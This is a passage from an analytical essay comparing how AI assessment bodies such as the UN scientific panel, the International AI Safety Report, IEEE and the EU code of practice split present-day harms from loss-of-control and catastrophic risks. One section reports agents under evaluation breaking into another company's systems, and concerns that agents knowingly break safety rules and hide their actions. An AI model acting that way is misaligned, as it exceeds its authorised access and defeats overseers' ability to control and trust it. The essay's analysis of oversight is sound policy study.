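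Tucker and colleagues also complain that the panel emphasizes advanced AI and catastrophic risk and covers the harms of existing systems in less depth. They suspect that this emphasis reflects the research interests of prominent members, and say that nobody can check because the panel hasn't explained how it ranked its topics. Measured by space, the complaint is only partly right. Two of the seven domains and two of the eight general findings are mainly about information, rights, culture and children, and the panel describes at length a 14-year-old's suicide after conversations with a chatbot. In the executive summary, the paragraph on documented harms is about 130 words and the one on future risks is about 145.

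The critics have a stronger case on the order of the findings and on publicity. Rapid progress in AI capabilities comes first among the general findings and human rights come last. The panel's central warning on its web page for the *Preliminary Report* is that safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's capabilities. The critics are also right that the treatment of discrimination is thin. Bengio told the General Assembly that the panel as a whole had picked the most pressing themes for policy, but that doesn't explain what standard it used.

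### Dividing a single topic by evidence

In September 2026 the panel tried a different arrangement in its first thematic brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*. The brief concerns an incident that summer in which AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. It covers both what the incident shows and where the same mechanisms might lead in more capable agents, but keeps the two separate.

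The panel summarised its argument in a press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026). Researchers had long warned that loss of control requires a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allows it. Bengio said all three were now present together in a real system outside the laboratory. The panel says the immediate lesson is that people overlooked basic cybersecurity practices. More seriously, it fears that agents trained by today's methods can develop their own goals, knowingly break safety rules and hide what they do. The panel does not predict a severe loss of control, but it does not treat the uncertainty as a sign that AI will stay controllable.

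That is a more careful treatment than the Preliminary Report's single paragraph under "looking ahead", because readers can accept the account of the incident and still reject the projection. The assessment still depends heavily on how loss of control is defined. The panel defines it as people no longer being able to count on steering, limiting or halting an autonomous AI system. The narrower definition in the second International AI Safety Report also requires that they have no clear way to regain control. An incident that people managed to stop can count as evidence of unreliable control under the panel's definition, but it does not meet the narrower one.

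The clearer layout didn't prevent a dispute. In *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) argue that the panel treats the breach mainly as a failure to align a model, when it was a failure of corporate oversight. In their view, this presents a company's misconduct as a technical mystery and sidelines ordinary legal liability. The press release shows that the panel did mention neglected security practices, and even called them the default interpretation, so the critics are objecting to its emphasis. But their objection concerns the half of the brief that was supposed to be uncontroversial. Everyone agrees that the agents broke in, but people who disagree about AI risk also disagree about why, and putting the explanation under a heading such as "what the incident shows" doesn't resolve that disagreement.

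They also ask why the panel chose this case first. In July the panel had named the environment, child safety and the effectiveness of governance instruments as likely subjects for briefs. It had also promised to respond to pressing issues as they arose, and the breach was certainly one. But a panel that responds to events will favour risks that produce dramatic incidents over risks such as discrimination, which do steady damage.

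### Two older documents with a section for the long term

Earlier groups gave distant risks a section of their own. In January 2017, researchers at a Future of Life Institute conference in California agreed on the Asilomar AI Principles. The 23 principles are grouped under three headings: research issues (five), ethics and values (thirteen), and longer-term issues (five). The last five deal with the possible upper limits of AI capabilities, the need to plan for a profound change in the history of life, catastrophic and existential risks, self-improving systems, and the purposes that superintelligence should serve.

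The Asilomar organisers kept only principles that at least 90% of attendees supported, so the longer-term ones had to pass the same test as those on privacy or transparency. The shared list also gave the longer-term principles a wider audience. California's legislature endorsed all 23 Asilomar Principles in 2018, including the one on superintelligence. Legislators would probably have been less willing to endorse a separate document on existential risk.

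The headings don't separate the topics cleanly. The section on ethics and values includes two central ideas of AI safety: that highly autonomous systems should have goals aligned with human values, and that humans should choose how to delegate decisions to AI. One principle covers human dignity, rights and cultural diversity, but none of the 23 mentions bias or discrimination. Having a section for longer-term issues evidently doesn't guarantee that the rest of a document will cover the best-known present-day harms.

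The European Commission's 52-member High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence shows how such a section can change between a draft and a final text. Its Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI of December 2018 listed "potential longer-term concerns" among the group's critical concerns, after identification without consent, covert AI systems, the scoring of citizens and lethal autonomous weapons. The examples were artificial consciousness, artificial moral agents and general AI that improves itself without supervision. The group called such scenarios perhaps very unlikely but potentially very harmful. It acknowledged that its members had not agreed on the critical concerns and asked the public for comments.

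The final Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI of April 2019 kept a weaker version of the passage. The group moved the examples into a footnote and added there that many people consider them unrealistic. It also moved all the critical concerns from the opening chapter on ethical foundations to a section of examples near the end. It still called for regular assessments of longer-term concerns but did not say who should carry them out.

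The group addressed discrimination more fully. It made diversity, non-discrimination and fairness one of its seven requirements for trustworthy AI and wrote questions that developers could use to check their systems. Human oversight was another requirement, and its questions included whether someone could safely stop a system. The main text therefore covered the practical side of keeping control under human oversight, while the section on the longer term kept only the concerns that nobody yet knew how to act on.

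### Is a separate section easier to cut?

A self-contained section is in principle easier to cut, because an editor can delete it without rewriting anything else. The two older cases only modestly support this worry, since both groups kept their sections. The European group weakened its section, but it also softened its treatment of present-day uses of AI. Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher in the group, wrote in *Ethics washing made in Europe* (2019) that he had helped draw up "red lines" for uses such as autonomous weapons and state scoring of citizens, and that industry representatives and other members then insisted on removing the phrase. He was a party to the dispute, but the final text is consistent with his account, since it refers only to critical concerns.

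Spreading a risk over many chapters carries the opposite danger, that readers may not notice when it is left out. Deleting one heading could not have removed loss of control or discrimination from the UN report. Yet discrimination, which comes up in five places, disappeared from the executive summary, with no missing heading to alert the reader. When a group shrinks a separate section, anyone who compares the draft with the final text can see the change. Readers could do this in the European case because the group published its draft, but the UN panel has not published the drafts its working groups exchanged.

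### When to choose this design

Separate chapters are the right choice if the panel divided the work because documented and possible harms need different evidence. Specialists can write about what they know, while the whole panel remains responsible for the result. Separate chapters also suit a panel whose main task is to give governments a common starting point, because readers who come for one subject also get the others, signed by the same people.

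The design works only if the members can read the whole text closely. The UN panel had 40 members and wrote fewer than 50 pages before the references, but still needed two or three meetings a week. If a panel has to write several hundred pages, most members will sign chapters they have only skimmed.

It also requires members who are willing to sign chapters on each other's subjects. If a large minority thinks that extinction is a fantasy, or that bias is a minor problem, the panel will cut the chapter they dislike to what they can tolerate, and readers will take what is left for the state of the science. A panel can reduce this danger by agreeing in advance that each chapter will report the range of expert views on its most disputed question and will be guaranteed a passage in the summary. If the members can't agree to that, they should deliberate in separate subgroups and sign their findings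 separately.

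## Separate subgroups within one panel

In this design, each track has its own members, chair and draft, so experts in one track can't veto the findings of the other.

Some of the veto goes to whoever appoints the members, since an organiser who fills a subgroup with sceptics can expect a sceptical draft. The rest goes to whoever combines the drafts and writes the summary. Members can get a contradiction fixed if they read the other subgroup's text while it is still being written, but after publication they can only complain.

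### A long-term subgroup that played down the long term

The AAAI panel of 2008–09 had 25 members, including its two chairs, according to AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures*. They talked by email and phone for several months and met in person once, at Asilomar in California in February 2009. The chairs, Horvitz and Selman, then wrote an interim report and published it that August.

AAAI framed the long-term question before any expert answered it, promising in its description of the panel's task to address "myths and potential realities of anxieties about long-term futures". The long-term subgroup, titled "Pace, Concerns, Control", therefore started from lay people's fears and science fiction plots. It considered the idea of an "intelligence explosion", in which computers begin to design computers more intelligent than themselves. Horvitz and Selman report that the experts were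 generally sceptical of this and of large-scale loss of control. The experts saw value in research on how to verify the behaviour of complex systems. Some also wanted a clearer definition of an intelligence explosion, so that researchers could judge how likely it was.

The panelists were all leading AI researchers, including Andrew Ng and Oren Etzioni, who both later argued publicly against warnings about advanced AI. Horvitz and Selman don't say who sat in which subgroup. They attribute the scepticism to the whole panel but the advice to reassure the public to one subgroup, so it's unclear whether the other two endorsed that advice.

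The long-term track did not continue as a separate group. *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence* (Horvitz, 2014) explained that many of the panel's topics were hard to address in a single setting. Horvitz persuaded Stanford University to host a century-long programme in which a new study panel reviews AI's effects every five years. Loss of control became one of 18 suggested topics, along with privacy, democracy and the economy. Horvitz thought it deserved study even if the anxieties were unwarranted, because researchers might show that the feared outcomes were infeasible or find ways to make them less likely. The AAAI's next big report, in March 2025, covered 17 topics. AIhub's *AAAI 2025 presidential panel on the future of AI research* (2025) records that the first in a series of public discussions by the report's contributors was on artificial general intelligence, and that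 Horvitz was one of the speakers.

### A committee whose chapter went missing

More than a hundred experts contributed to the first version of *Ethically Aligned Design* (2016), a set of draft recommendations from IEEE, a professional association of engineers with over 400,000 members. Eight committees each wrote a section. The committee on the safety of artificial general intelligence and superintelligence wrote seven of the 80 pages, one more than the committee on law.

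This committee was far more worried than the AAAI subgroup. It warned that unintended behaviour becomes more dangerous as AI systems become more capable, and that safety may be difficult to add to advanced systems later. It also thought future AI might change the world as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution. The AAAI had asked eminent researchers to examine other people's fears, whereas this committee's members had presumably joined because they took the subject seriously.

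The second version of IEEE's *Ethically Aligned Design*, in December 2017, added five sections to the original eight. The First Edition, published in 2019, has eleven chapters, and none of them is about general intelligence or superintelligence. In the acknowledgements, the editors thank three committees whose chapters they could not include "for timing reasons". These committees were working on general intelligence and superintelligence, autonomous weapons, and extended reality, which includes virtual reality. The editors left open the possibility of publishing all three chapters later, once IEEE had reviewed and accepted them.

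Timing may well be the true explanation. Extended reality is hardly a speculative danger, so the editors did not single out the long-term track. But the pre-publication review also considered how mature each chapter was, whether it fitted IEEE's policy statements, and whether IEEE could stay neutral in areas where it might later be active. An outsider can't tell whether any of these criteria held the chapter back. Richard Mallah, one of the committee's two chairs, also sat on the initiative's executive committee, so the long-term track missed the edition even though it was represented in the initiative's leadership.

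This case is stronger support than the Asilomar Principles or the European guidelines for the worry that a separate section is easy to cut, because the editors omitted an entire chapter and could publish the others without it. The committee seems to have had less influence in other ways too. IEEE lists 14 related technical standards projects and credits several to particular committees, but none to this one.

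### Four roundtables at Bletchley Park

The AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023 was a diplomatic meeting of about 150 representatives from governments, companies, universities and civil society. It was not an expert panel, but its British hosts divided the risks in much the same way. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023) contains the results of the first day's roundtables. Three covered the dangers of the most advanced systems: misuse, unpredictable leaps in capability, and loss of control. One covered the risks of integrating AI into society, including crime, disrupted elections and inequality. Another four discussed what companies, governments and scientists should do.

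Each roundtable had its own chair and summary, and two of the groups used the word "existential" differently. The group on loss of control, chaired by Singaporean minister Josephine Teo, concluded that current models posed no existential risk, but that there was too little evidence to rule out an existential threat from future ones. The group on society, chaired by Marietje Schaake of Stanford University, concluded that known systems already posed "an existential threat to democracy, human rights, civil rights, fairness, and equality". Teo's group was apparently talking about human survival and Schaake's about the survival of rights and institutions, but because their summaries were separate, neither group had to explain the difference.

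The UK government then summarised the whole summit in its *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023), reporting that participants recognised misuse, loss of control and leaps in capability as "particularly pressing". These were the subjects of the three frontier roundtables. In the next paragraph, the government gives the fourth group's conclusion but replaces "existential threat" with a suggestion that societal risks may pose an "urgent threat". It later reports that participants wanted current harms tackled with the same energy and urgency as frontier risks, which is hard to reconcile with calling only the frontier risks particularly pressing.

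The long-term track benefited from the summit. The participating countries agreed to support a report on the state of the science, led by Yoshua Bengio, which became the International AI Safety Report. On human rights and democracy, by contrast, the UK and other governments welcomed work already under way elsewhere, such as the Council of Europe's negotiations on an AI treaty.

### The working groups for the EU code

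The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a set of commitments that developers can adopt to comply with the AI Act, the EU's main AI law. It covers general-purpose models, which can perform a wide variety of tasks. Its drafters were writing rules rather than assessing evidence, but they also had to decide which risks mattered most.

Nearly 1,000 participants took part in the first plenary in September 2024, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The Commission's AI Office had set up four working groups:

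- Group 1: transparency and copyright
- Group 2: assessing systemic risks
- Group 3: technical measures against systemic risks
- Group 4: governance measures against systemic risks

The drafters took "systemic risk" in the Act to mean a risk that comes specifically from the capabilities of the most advanced models and could cause large-scale damage. The groups were divided by task rather than by type of harm, and none was responsible for present-day harms. Group 2 had the most influence over the choice of risks, because the other two groups had to find measures against the systemic risks it listed. In the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), 16 of the 18 commitments applied only to models with systemic risk.

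Participants could comment on the text, but only the 13 chairs and vice-chairs wrote it. The chairs received 354 written submissions on the first draft and 336 on the second. Everyone could read each draft when the chairs published it, and organisations could join several groups. CAIDP, an advocacy group, belonged to groups 1, 2 and 4. Developers of the models had additional workshops with the chairs in each round. The chairs also held a workshop for civil society, and BEUC, a European consumer organisation, thanked them for it in *Feedback to third draft of the AI Act's Code of Practice* (2025). No participant could veto a sentence, and the chairs decided what the text said until they handed over the final code in July 2025.

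### Named risks and broader risk types

The final European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, which groups 2, 3 and 4 produced, names four systemic risks. A company that signs the code must always assess them:

- Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear: the model makes it much easier to carry out an attack with such weapons, or makes the attack much worse.
- Loss of control: people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model.
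- Cyber offence: the model enables large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks, for example on critical infrastructure.
- Harmful manipulation: the model helps someone distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or powerful decision-makers.

The company must also look for five broader types of risk: to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. The examples include discrimination, invasion of privacy, environmental damage, concentration of power, child sexual abuse material and sexual images made without consent.

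The tiers differ in how easily a company can set a risk aside. For loss of control, it has to define measurable levels of capability, including at least one that its model hasn't reached, and use them to decide whether the risk is acceptable. For discrimination, it first decides whether the harm is systemic, which means that the harm is specific to the most advanced capabilities, has a significant impact on the EU market and can spread at scale. The assessment ends if the company concludes that the harm fails any of these tests. If the harm passes them all, the company may still use other criteria when levels of capability don't suit the risk.

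### The objection from civil society

The dispute over these tiers began with the first draft. The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT, 2024), a digital rights group, complained that the drafters prioritized "theoretical safety risks of unclear likelihood" over risks to fundamental rights that were supported by evidence. MediaLaws' *AI Code of Practice 2nd draft analysis* shows that the second draft already had a separate list of other risks, including privacy, surveillance and child abuse material. Tech Policy Press' *Human Rights Are Universal, Not Optional* reports that the third draft also moved discrimination from the compulsory list to the optional one.

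This move drew more protest than dozens of pages of technical commitments. In CDT's *Civil society's urgent warning* (2025), campaigners told the responsible Commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, that the code must not abandon fundamental rights and the protection of children. Lawmakers who had negotiated the AI Act wrote in their *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code* (2025) that voluntary assessment of risks to rights and democracy "was never the intention" of their agreement, and that narrowing a law through a code of practice was undemocratic.

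The drafters' reason was legal. They listed being "specific to high-impact capabilities" as an essential feature of a systemic risk, meaning capabilities at least equal to those of the most advanced models. In a statement published with the final text, the chairs of the safety chapter called this requirement the core of the Act's definition. They had written the chapter assuming that only about 5 to 15 companies would fall under it, and they urged the Commission to apply the obligations only to risks specific to the frontier.

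CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) calls this reading too narrow. The Act's definition expressly mentions negative effects on fundamental rights, and one of its recitals (the explanatory passages before the legal articles) gives harmful bias and discrimination as examples. Both sides can therefore cite the law. CDT treats damage to rights as a systemic risk in its own right, rather than following the drafters in treating it as something a frontier risk may cause.

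The drafters' test is consistent, but it tends to exclude well-documented harms. It covers only what the newest models alone can do, so the strength of the evidence hardly matters. Harms with a long record usually come from ordinary systems. An employer, for example, doesn't need an advanced model to discriminate against applicants. As a result, the drafters name manipulation as a risk despite thin evidence that AI has made it widespread, but they don't name discrimination, which nobody doubts happens.

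The critics won a concession in the final text, which requires companies to consider all five types of risk and decide which are systemic. The third draft had let companies ignore the risks on the lower tier. An organiser who wants to avoid a similar fight should state explicitly that a list of named risks reflects a legal or technical test. Otherwise, readers will take it for a ranking of importance.

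### The Oxford proposal

In April 2025, while governments were still negotiating the UN's scientific panel on AI, three researchers proposed a different division. Morse, Trager and Lall (2025), in *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI*, recommended four working groups of 15 to 20 experts each:

| Working group | Main subjects | Suggested partner organisation |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities and risks | Malicious use, malfunction, loss of control | UK AI Security Institute |
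| Impacts | Jobs, the economy, climate, privacy | UNESCO |
| Accessibility | Training, adoption, helping countries build capacity | UN Development Programme |
| Sustainable development goals | AI in health, energy and agriculture | International Telecommunication Union |

The proposal puts capabilities and risks in one group because judging a danger such as loss of control requires technical knowledge of what the models can do. The impacts group would need economists and other social scientists. This roughly separates speculative risks from present-day ones, but malicious use and malfunction are already happening, so the risk group would also have documented harms to assess. Neither mandate mentions discrimination. Experts could treat it as a malfunction of the model or as an effect on society, and each group might leave it to the other.

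The term "systemic risks" could also cause confusion. Morse and colleagues use it for changes to the labour market, climate impact and threats to privacy, which they assign to the impacts group. The EU code uses it for biological weapons and loss of control, so an expert who had worked on the code would look for systemic risks in the wrong group.

The most useful part of the proposal is its rule about who approves what. Each working group would agree on its own report by consensus, include every credible position, and immediately publish the report as a preliminary draft. It would then consult a central committee of 15 to 20 independent experts about the final version. If IEEE had followed this rule, readers in 2019 would have had the chapter on superintelligence in some form, whatever was delaying the review. The groups would see each other's work only when it became public, which is late,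 but they would report every six months and could correct contradictions in the next round.

The central committee would write the annual summary. Morse and colleagues suggest giving this job to its generalists, so that the chair of one working group doesn't summarise the work of the others. A council of 40 governments would then review the text. Any government could add a footnote of dissent, and two-thirds of them could change the wording. The UN's climate panel, which also has working groups, requires consensus. Morse and colleagues prefer voting because an annual report on AI can't wait for every government to agree. But their rule would let 27 governments rewrite a finding even if every scientist objected.

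The UN instead let its panel's members take part in every working group, which gives them more chance to influence each other's drafts but leaves their own drafts less protected from that influence.

### Size, membership and sign-off

The organisers of these panels made different choices about how many groups would cover long-term or frontier risks, who could join those groups and who controlled the joint text.

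| Panel | Groups on long-term or frontier risks | Membership | Control of the joint text |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAAI | 1 of 3 | Subgroup lists not given; one joint meeting | The two chairs |
| IEEE (2016) | 1 of 8 | Separate committees | Central review |
| Bletchley Park | 3 of the 4 on risks | Only the chairs named | UK government |
| EU code | 3 of 4 | Overlapping | 13 chairs and vice-chairs |
| Oxford proposal | 1 of 4 | Separate, linked through the chairs | Expert committee, then governments |

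Morse and colleagues would give every group the same number of experts, but this does not by itself give the tracks equal standing, because a track with three groups still has three chairs, three drafts and three claims to space in the summary. At Bletchley Park, one roundtable had to cover elections, crime and inequality, and its members could hardly discuss any of them in depth. An organiser who wants the tracks to have equal standing should count the groups in each track as well as the seats in each group, and fix each track's share of the summary before anyone starts writing.

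Overlapping membership lets people notice contradictions early, but it favours organisations with enough staff to attend everything. CAIDP took part in three groups, which a smaller charity probably could not do. Exclusive membership takes less staff time, and members can speak more freely among people who share their assumptions, but they may never hear a serious objection. A reasonable compromise is to give each group its own members but let two or three experts sit in both, with the right to see drafts from the start.

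Joint sign-off gives each group back its veto over the other's findings. Separate sign-off lets a group keep its findings intact, but whoever writes the summary can still weaken them, as the UK did with the fourth roundtable's "existential threat". To prevent this, each group should publish its signed draft before work on the summary begins, and its chair should approve the summary's sentences about that group's findings but have no say over those about the other track. If the two tracks use a word such as "existential" or "systemic" differently, the editors should define both meanings in the summary and leave the drafts unchanged.

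## Separate bodies with separate mandates

When separate bodies assess different risks, no one has to compare those risks in a shared summary. Each body can choose the experts, sources and timetable that suit its subject, and a dispute in one doesn't hold up the other. But one body may drop a topic because it wrongly expects another to cover it. International assessment of AI has moved towards this design since 2024, when a group of researchers proposed it in detail, so the plan can be compared with the result.

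### The Carnegie and Oxford proposal

Pouget and 23 colleagues wrote their proposal after a July 2024 workshop that the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, held with Oxford University's AI Governance Initiative. At the time, the UK-led expert report that became the International AI Safety Report had appeared only in an interim edition, and UN members were still negotiating over a panel. Pouget and colleagues argued that no single institution could do the whole job, because the job's requirements conflict. Governments are more likely to accept findings they helped to draft, but their involvement slows the work and can weaken the text. Peer review makes sources more reliable, but much of the best research on advanced AI is published without it, and companies keep much of the relevant data to themselves.

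Pouget and colleagues recommended two reports. The UN would produce a broad one on AI's risks and benefits, modelled on its climate panel's assessments. Those assessments typically take five to seven years, and representatives of 195 governments approve the summary line by line. Pouget and colleagues thought this negotiation was valuable in itself, because the officials involved also work in other international forums and in their own governments.

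An international group of independent academics would write the narrow report, on the risks of advanced AI, at least once a year. Governments could endorse the list of questions but would have little influence over the answers. This would free the academics to discuss forecasts and scenarios, which governments might politicise. Critics have accused the climate panel, for example, of making overly optimistic predictions for the sake of compromise.

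Only this last reason concerns speculative risks in particular. Speed and technical depth matter just as much for a fast-moving present-day harm such as AI-assisted fraud. Pouget and colleagues limited the narrow report to advanced AI, not to harms that have yet to happen. *How the global community can come together to understand AI's risks*, a commentary on the OECD's AI website, soon blurred this distinction by describing the narrow report as one on "extreme risks". A report on extreme risks could leave out job losses and sexual deepfakes, which a report on advanced AI would cover.

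The narrow report also needed a permanent host. Pouget and colleagues compared three candidates on competence, independence, resistance to political disputes and global inclusiveness, and none scored well on everything:

- The OECD has long experience of producing yearly technical reports, but China is not a member and decisions require consensus among 38 governments.
- The International Science Council, which brings together scientific organisations from around the world, is more independent and more inclusive, but it depends on project funding.
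- The network of national AI safety institutes has technical staff and contacts in the companies, but in 2024 it included only ten countries and the EU.

They advised against making the UN the host, but thought a UN-led scientific report would be best if only one process were possible.

To connect the two reports, they suggested a memorandum of understanding in which the UN would formally request the expert report each year as an input to its own. The bodies could also offer each other membership or observer seats, hold joint events, and share advisers, experts or staff. A formal link isn't essential. The UN drew on the 2006 Stern Review of the economics of climate change, which the UK government had commissioned, because it was good.

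Pouget and colleagues warned against linking the two bodies too closely. If the experts had to wait for the diplomats, their report would be late, and if the two bodies felt pressure to harmonise their findings, the experts would lose their independence. They also warned the UN against relying on the expert report as its only source on advanced AI, because governments that had no part in the report might reject it. These warnings are sensible, but they all concern bodies that are too close, and the proposal has no rule for a topic that both bodies leave out.

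### A panel of scientists instead of governments

The UN did not follow the approach it took on climate. Costa Rica and Spain led negotiations that The Global Observatory's *Four Ways the International Scientific Panel on AI Should Approach AI Risk* (2025) calls "arduous". The General Assembly adopted the resolution by consensus on 26 August 2025. The resolution gave the panel a broad mandate to assess AI's opportunities, risks and impacts, but only outside the military domain.

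More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied for the 40 seats, according to the United Nations. The Secretary-General recommended a list, and the General Assembly appointed the members to three-year terms in February 2026, with no more than two of any nationality. They serve in a personal capacity and promise not to take instructions from any government. Nobody at the UN reviews or approves their findings.

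This is close to the arrangement that Pouget and colleagues advised against. The UN has separated science from diplomacy by creating two institutions, whereas they wanted two reports. They feared that a purely scientific process at the UN would water down the treatment of AI risks and still lack the legitimacy of government involvement. The first fear looks mistaken so far, since the panel's best-known critics complain that it overemphasizes catastrophic risk. The second is harder to judge after one report. Governments helped choose the members and can discuss the findings at a yearly conference, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, but they haven't had to approve any of the report's text.

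The UN panel also works much faster than they expected. It first met on 3 March 2026 and published its Preliminary Report on 1 July. It will report every year and can issue briefs in between. The International AI Safety Report is also annual, and its team began publishing interim updates in October 2025 with the First Key Update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025). The difference in speed was one of the main reasons for having two bodies, and it has largely disappeared.

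Depth is still a good reason for separate bodies. Bengio and colleagues had more than 30 writers and filled about 150 pages before the references, three times as many as the UN panel, on a narrower subject. But the safety report still lacks the permanent international host that Pouget and colleagues wanted. In *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a web page accompanying the first full edition, the UK government said it would provide the secretariat until countries agreed on a long-term host. A year later, nine of the 14 secretariat staff named in the second edition worked for the UK AI Security Institute, and the other five for Mila, the Quebec research institute that Bengio founded.

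### How the safety report narrowed

The safety report initially took a wider view of harm. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) reported that general-purpose AI was already causing harm through deepfakes, scams and biased outputs. It listed large-scale unemployment, terrorism and loss of control among the worst outcomes that might follow. Pouget and colleagues already considered this scope narrow because it left out facial recognition and social media recommendation algorithms.

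The first full edition, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), came out in January and also covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects. The experts found that evidence of bias in general-purpose AI had grown since the interim edition and that researchers had detected new forms of bias. They found no evidence of widespread privacy violations, but thought the use of AI in healthcare and in monitoring workers created new risks.

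The 2025 edition sorted risks by how they arise. Mila's *Launch of the First International Report on AI Safety* lists the categories as malicious use, malfunctions, and systemic risks from widespread adoption. Malfunctions included both bias, a typical concern of AI ethics, and loss of control, a typical concern of AI safety. Silicon Republic's *‘The stakes are high’* reported reliability problems as the third malfunction. In the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues kept the three categories but listed only reliability problems and loss of control as malfunctions.

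Bengio wrote in his foreword that the team had narrowed the scope to emerging risks after extensive consultation. He said that rigorous analysis is especially valuable where uncertainty is high, and that a narrower report would complement other efforts, including the UN panel. According to a footnote, the previous edition also covered bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright.

The second edition came out in February 2026, the same month the General Assembly appointed the UN panel. So the team left these subjects to a panel that had not yet met or agreed on an outline.

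### What each body covers

The table compares the two editions of the safety report with the Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. For the safety report, "yes" means a risk has its own section.

| Risk | Safety report 2025 | Safety report 2026 | UN Preliminary Report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud and sexual deepfakes | Yes | Yes | At length, mainly on deepfakes |
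| Influence and manipulation | Yes | Yes | At length |
| Cyberattacks | Yes | Yes | At length |
| Biological and chemical weapons | Yes | Yes | Short passages |
| Loss of control | Yes | Yes | Short passages |
| Job losses | Yes | Yes | At length |
| Loss of human autonomy | No | Yes | At length |
| Concentration of the AI market | Yes | No | At length |
| Bias and discrimination | Yes | No | Short passages |
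| Privacy | Yes | No | Short passages |
| Environmental damage | Yes | No | Short passages |
| Copyright | Yes | No | In passing |
| Military AI | No | No | Excluded |

The safety report dropped its sections on five risks, and the UN panel covers only one of them, market concentration, at length. The panel reports that single companies hold at least 80% of the world market at several steps in the advanced AI supply chain, and that private firms produced 91% of notable AI models in 2025.

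The panel covers the other four less well. It describes AI's growing use of energy and water but estimates neither, and notes that there is no standard way to measure them. On privacy, it writes mainly about surveillance by governments and businesses and the intimate data people give to companion chatbots. It doesn't say whether researchers have found evidence of widespread privacy violations, which was missing in 2025. It mentions copyright only twice, once to say that investors need legal clarity about training data and once in a list of laws that may have to adapt. Nobody has updated the 2025 section on copyright.

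Both bodies now cover seven of the 13 risks, more than half. Some of this duplication is useful. On jobs, for example, the UN panel cites a relative fall of about 15% in employment among American workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI, as well as Danish data that show almost no effect. This evidence is consistent with the safety report's findings.

The two bodies give governments different impressions of AI manipulation. Bengio and colleagues found little systematic evidence that it was widespread or unusually effective. Five months later, the UN panel wrote that the scale of AI-assisted disinformation was undermining trustworthy information, and that deepfakes had "heavily influenced" some elections. The panel is more cautious in its own case study, where it acknowledges that experts disagree about how much AI contributed to the best-known cases. New evidence may explain part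 of the difference, but neither body has a duty to reconcile its findings with the other's, so ministers who read both reports must decide which to believe.

Both bodies leave out military AI. The UN panel excludes it, along with military aspects of chemical and biological misuse, because the resolution does. The World Internet Conference's assessment doesn't cover military AI either. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026) calls military uses an important part of AI safety governance but leaves them outside its scope. Governments negotiate rules on autonomous weapons under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, but no regular scientific assessment supports those negotiations.

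Another gap is in the coverage of AI systems that perform a single task, such as ranking job applicants or deciding who gets a loan. The safety report covers only general-purpose AI. The UN panel could cover any civilian AI, but it made general-purpose systems its main topic. It discusses task-specific systems mostly for their benefits in medicine, education and farming, with surveillance and social media algorithms as the main exceptions. Much of the best-documented AI discrimination comes from task-specific systems, which is one reason the panel says so little about discrimination.

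### A division by research community

The two bodies have not divided the risks into present and future ones. Bengio and colleagues write that some emerging risks are already causing documented harm, and their report includes sections on fraud, sexual deepfakes, job losses and, unlike the 2025 edition, human autonomy. The UN panel warns of catastrophic outcomes, and its first thematic brief was on loss of control.

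The official criterion, that a risk arises at the frontier of AI capabilities, doesn't fully explain the choice either. Criminals can commit fraud with old models, and the newest models can still be biased. By that criterion, there would be about as much reason to include a section on bias as one on fraud.

The division between AI ethics and AI safety fits better. The safety report dropped four of the five topics that Häggström lists as typical of AI ethics and kept only deepfake misinformation, which involves malicious use. Bengio and colleagues trace their focus to the declaration that governments signed at Bletchley Park in 2023. It singled out misuse, control and cybersecurity as risks of frontier AI and mentioned fairness, accountability and privacy as broader issues.

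The team included ethics researchers. Arvind Narayanan, who had replied to the extinction statement in 2023, and Marietje Schaake, who had chaired the Bletchley roundtable on society, were senior advisers to the 2026 edition. Carina Prunkl, who had criticised the split between near-term and long-term AI in 2020, was one of its two lead writers. They could shape how the team treated the subjects it covered, but a senior adviser can't do much for a subject outside the scope of a report about emerging risks.

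The team didn't have to divide the subject this way either. Qiao and colleagues cover crime, false information, critical systems, employment and catastrophic risks in one assessment. They say the conditions that could trigger the catastrophic risks are still poorly understood, but they don't leave those risks to another body.

### One chair, shared experts and borrowed findings

The strongest link between the safety report and the UN panel is Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the report and co-chairs the panel. UN panel members Bernhard Schölkopf and Teresa Ludermir were senior advisers to the 2026 safety report. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) lists Balaraman Ravindran, another UN panel member, as an author. The UN also nominated a representative to the group that advised Bengio on the 2026 edition.

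Pouget and colleagues recommended that the two bodies share experts, but they don't seem to have anticipated a shared chair. Yoshua Bengio's power differs between the two. He has ultimate responsibility for the safety report's text, although he and the writers decide on the content jointly. On the UN panel, he is one of 40 members and co-chairs with Maria Ressa, who is known for her work on disinformation and press freedom.

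A shared expert can pass information between two bodies but can't commit either of them to use it. Having Bengio as chair of both should have helped with the handover, since he knew exactly which subjects the safety report had dropped and why. He was in a position to tell the UN panel in March that it would have to cover them, and perhaps he did. But the panel had about four months and 40 people's priorities to accommodate, and copyright still got only two passing mentions.

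The links are also one-sided. Bengio and colleagues say their report is meant to complement the UN panel, but the panel names the safety report only in its list of references. The panel calls existing assessments valuable but limited by geography, sector or lack of continuity, and the United Nations says the panel fills a gap that no existing body addresses. Neither the panel's report nor the UN's published answers about its work mention a memorandum of understanding with the safety report.

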